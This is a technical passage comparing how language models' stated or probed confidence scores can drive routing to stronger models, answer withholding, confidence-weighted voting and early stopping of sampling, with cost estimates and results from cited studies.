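Suppose an application has 1,000 maths questions and sends the 300 with the lowest confidence to a stronger model. With RLCR, the local model writes 840 tokens on each of those 300 questions, which the application then discards. With CoCA, it writes only 10 tokens on each, because the confidence score comes before the answer. If RLCR and CoCA answers are equally long, the early score saves 300 × 830 = 249,000 tokens, or about 30 percent of what the local model would otherwise write. The real saving may be larger, because hard questions get longer responses. RLCR's responses average 392 tokens on GSM8K but more than 1,000 on AIME.

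Against this saving stand the errors that a weaker score lets through. Suppose that the local model would get 700 of the questions right, and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. AUROC then determines which 300 questions the application sends on:

| Score | AUROC | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers given up | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
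| Random choice | 0.50 | 90 | 210 | 210 |
| CoCA, maths average | 0.73 | 156 | 144 | 144 |
| RLCR, maths average | 0.85 | 198 | 102 | 102 |
| CoCA, Math500 | 0.86 | 202 | 98 | 98 |
| RLCR, Math500 | 0.91 | 224 | 76 | 76 |

By the maths averages, the early score keeps 42 more wrong answers, or one for every 5,900 tokens it saves. By the more reliable Math500 figures, it keeps 22 more, or one for every 11,000 tokens. With responses this short, the savings wouldn't justify the extra wrong answers for most purposes. If each answer took 10,000 tokens, as it can with a reasoning model, the early score would save almost 3 million tokens on the same 300 questions.

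The bell curves are a simplification, but they fit at least one measured case well. *TypedBench* (2026) tests small classification models that pass low-confidence answers to a larger hosted model. One model detected phishing with 70.6 percent accuracy, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.68. Replacing its least confident 34 percent of answers raised accuracy to 85.8 percent, compared with 80.4 percent for replacing the same share at random. The bell-curve calculation gives 85.7 percent for the confidence-based replacement.

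In the same benchmark, much of the savings disappeared because each request contained eight questions about one item. Replacing only 9 percent of the answers meant calling the larger model for 66 percent of the requests.

How much an early score saves overall also depends on the price of the stronger model. Let one answer from the local model cost 1 and one from the stronger model cost γ, and let r be the share of questions sent on. Ignoring the few tokens of the score itself, the average cost per question is:

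- with an early score, (1 − r) + rγ
- with a late score, 1 + rγ
- with a vote over k local answers, k + rγ

Sending every question to the stronger model costs γ per question. An early score costs less than this when γ is above 1, a late score when γ is above 1/(1 − r), and a vote when γ is above k/(1 − r). If the application sends 30 percent of questions to the stronger model (r = 0.3) and each vote uses ten answers (k = 10), these thresholds are 1, 1.4 and 14.

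*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) derives the last condition for semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. At its best setting, the stronger model had to cost about 23 times as much as the small one before routing saved money. Changing the threshold can't remove the overhead of sampling, because the small model has to produce all its samples before the router can decide. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which routes the grading of students' answers, uses stated confidence to avoid this overhead.

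If the stronger model costs 20 times as much as the local one, the average cost is 7.0 with a late score and 6.7 with an early one. The early score saves only 4 percent, and better discrimination is probably worth more than that. If the stronger model costs only twice as much, the averages are 1.6 and 1.3, and the early score saves 19 percent.

Li and colleagues propose routing as a use for CoCA but measure only token use and the quality of the confidence score. Wang and colleagues tested routing with confidence stated after the answer. Their local model, Qwen3-8B, answered every question, and a router sent the doubtful ones to Qwen3.7-Flash. They set the threshold so that no more than 2 percent of questions would end with a wrong local answer that the stronger model would have got right. With DCPO training alone, the router had to send 82.9 percent of the questions to the stronger model.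 Adding CalibSFT reduced this to 33.3 percent and raised the saving in the stronger model's tokens from 5.6 to 43.5 percent.

That saving doesn't account for the local model's own tokens, including those in the third of its answers that the router discarded. The router kept two thirds of the questions on the local model but saved less than half of the stronger model's tokens, so it mostly sent on the long questions.

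*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) measured the same effect in time and energy on multilingual tasks. When the small model passed a quarter of the questions to the large model, total time fell by 27.5 to 58.2 percent compared with using only the large model. When it passed half, total time fell by 0.9 to 32.3 percent, and in one case energy use rose slightly.

Confidence routing beat random routing on reading comprehension and topic classification. On a set of harder exam questions, it had no significant advantage for two of the three model families. Confidence routing reached 20 to 25 percent accuracy on that set, while an ideal router would have reached 33 to 36 percent. This is partly because low confidence predicts only that the small model will fail. Sending a question to the large model is a waste if that model fails too, and different models often fail on the same questions.

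### Showing, withholding or checking an answer

An application that decides whether to show an answer needs a score for that particular answer. A score produced before the answer rates only the question, so it can't help a reviewer choose which of two attempts at the same question to check. The application can still use it to decline a question before the model starts answering.

Once the answer exists, the computation needed to produce a score depends on how much more text a model has to read or write. The estimates below are for a 7-billion-parameter model, a 100-token question and an 840-token response with a short final answer. The second query uses a prompt like that of Kumaran and colleagues, whose instructions and list of ten confidence classes come to about 250 tokens.

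| Source of the score | Extra tokens read | Extra tokens written | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the same response | 0 | about 10 | training, for good calibration |
| Second query without the trace | about 350 | about 10 | none |
| Second query with the trace | about 1,200 | about 10 | a visible trace |
| Linear probe | 0 | 0 | hidden states and marked answers |
| Second 7-billion-parameter model | about 940 | 0 | marked answers, training, and memory for another model |

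A model processes text much faster than it generates it, because it can process a whole prompt at once but must generate tokens one at a time. A second query that includes the trace may therefore add little delay, even though it needs more computation than the original response did. The probe adds almost no computation, since it performs a few thousand multiplications, while the model performs roughly 14 billion operations per token.

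Leaving out the trace cuts the input by about 70 percent, but it may harm calibration. Continuing the original conversation also reduces processing, because the server can reuse its stored computations for the trace and read only the new instructions. However, this leaves the answer in the assistant's turn, where models tend to overrate it. Moving the answer to a user message means processing the trace again.

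A second full model is the most demanding option, since another 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight. But it needn't be slow. IPoET, which uses a second full model, took slightly less time than RLCR. Heads often transfer poorly, so they may need retraining for new kinds of question.

### Voting among several answers

Confidence-weighted voting requires scores that can be compared across answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a question five times. It gives 12 three times, with confidences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and 15 twice, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7. A majority vote selects 12, but a confidence-weighted vote selects 15, because the confidences for 15 sum to 1.5 and those for 12 sum to 1.0.

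When Damani and colleagues tested voting with RLCR, a vote weighted by stated confidence was more accurate than a plain majority vote or taking the single most confident answer. It was also more accurate than two methods that used the average likelihood of the response instead of the stated confidence. Accuracy rose with the number of samples for every method.

Weighting votes by confidence can change the result only if the confidences differ enough. To overturn a three-to-two majority, the minority's average confidence must be more than 1.5 times the majority's, which is impossible if the model always writes something between 0.9 and 1. Confidence stated before the answer has the same problem even when it is well calibrated, because every response to the same question should open with the same number.

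A second query can also supply the weights for a vote among repeated answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) had five models answer each question eight times by searching for documents, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. Weighting votes by this confidence beat a plain majority in 12 of 20 combinations of model and test, and did worse in 6. The gains were largest on BrowseComp, a hard test of web research, where accuracy rose by 5.6 points on average. On FRAMES, where the plain majority was already right at least 82 percent of the time, accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

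Kook and colleagues got better results when they weighted each answer by how many of its words appeared in the best-matching document the model had retrieved, which needs no further call to the model. This word-overlap signal beat the second query in 13 of the 20 combinations and lost in 4. Using both signals beat word overlap alone in 9, but the researchers chose the mixing weight separately for each combination to maximise its accuracy, which inflates that result.

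### Deciding when to stop sampling

Confidence can also determine how many answers to sample. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, use the numbers from a model trained with C3RL in a procedure called CAS. It samples one answer at a time and adds up the confidences for each distinct answer. If c₁ is the largest total and c₂ the second largest, it computes

P = ∫₀^0.5 x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx / ∫₀^1 x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx

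and stops when P reaches a chosen threshold. If all the answers agree, c₂ is 0 and P is 1 − 0.5^(c₁ + 1). With a threshold of 0.95, four matching answers are enough if each has a confidence of 0.9, but it takes twelve if each has 0.3.

An older method, Adaptive-Consistency, applies the same rule to plain vote counts. The table gives the average number of samples that each method needed to match the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote:

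| Test questions | Adaptive-Consistency | CAS |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| Other text questions | 12.9 | 5.2 |
| Questions with images | 15.2 | 7.1 |

These numbers depend partly on the choice of thresholds. At the same threshold, CAS never stops before Adaptive-Consistency when all the answers agree, because no confidence exceeds 1. Its savings must come from a lower threshold, or from cases where the competing answers have low confidence. Yang and colleagues adjusted each method's threshold until its accuracy matched the 64-sample vote. A user who must set the threshold in advance may save less.

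CAS seems to identify the questions that need more samples. On text questions where it stopped within four samples, continuing to 64 changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percent. On the rest, accuracy rose from 49.0 to 54.5 percent. But CAS had little advantage over Adaptive-Consistency when the model had not yet had C3RL training, or when the budget was below eight samples.

The bound in *CITE* (2026) suggests that weighting answers by confidence shortens sampling when it widens the gap between the leading answer and its closest rival without taking too much weight from the leader. If the leading answer appears in 50 percent of samples and its rival in 30 percent, the gap is 0.20. Confidences of 0.9 for the leader and 0.3 for the rival widen the gap to 0.36. A confidence of 0.5 for both narrows it to 0.10, so uninformative confidence can make sampling take longer.

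A model can also revise one answer instead of starting again. In *SVR* (2026), the model judges its answer and states a confidence after each attempt, and the judgment and confidence together determine whether it tries again. This method matched the accuracy of ten-sample voting with about as much computation as five samples. Such stopping rules may need retuning for each model. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) warns that many depend on a particular model's internal representations or calibration, which may limit their use with other models, prompts and tests.

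When samples run in parallel, a confidence score can be useful before the reasoning is finished. *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) computes a score for successive segments of each response. Within the first 4,000 tokens, the score was positively correlated with correctness on about 75 percent of questions, though the correlation was statistically significant on only 21 of 55. Later segments gave stronger correlations, but even the early ones contain information about the particular attempt, so a program could use them to drop weak attempts before they finish.
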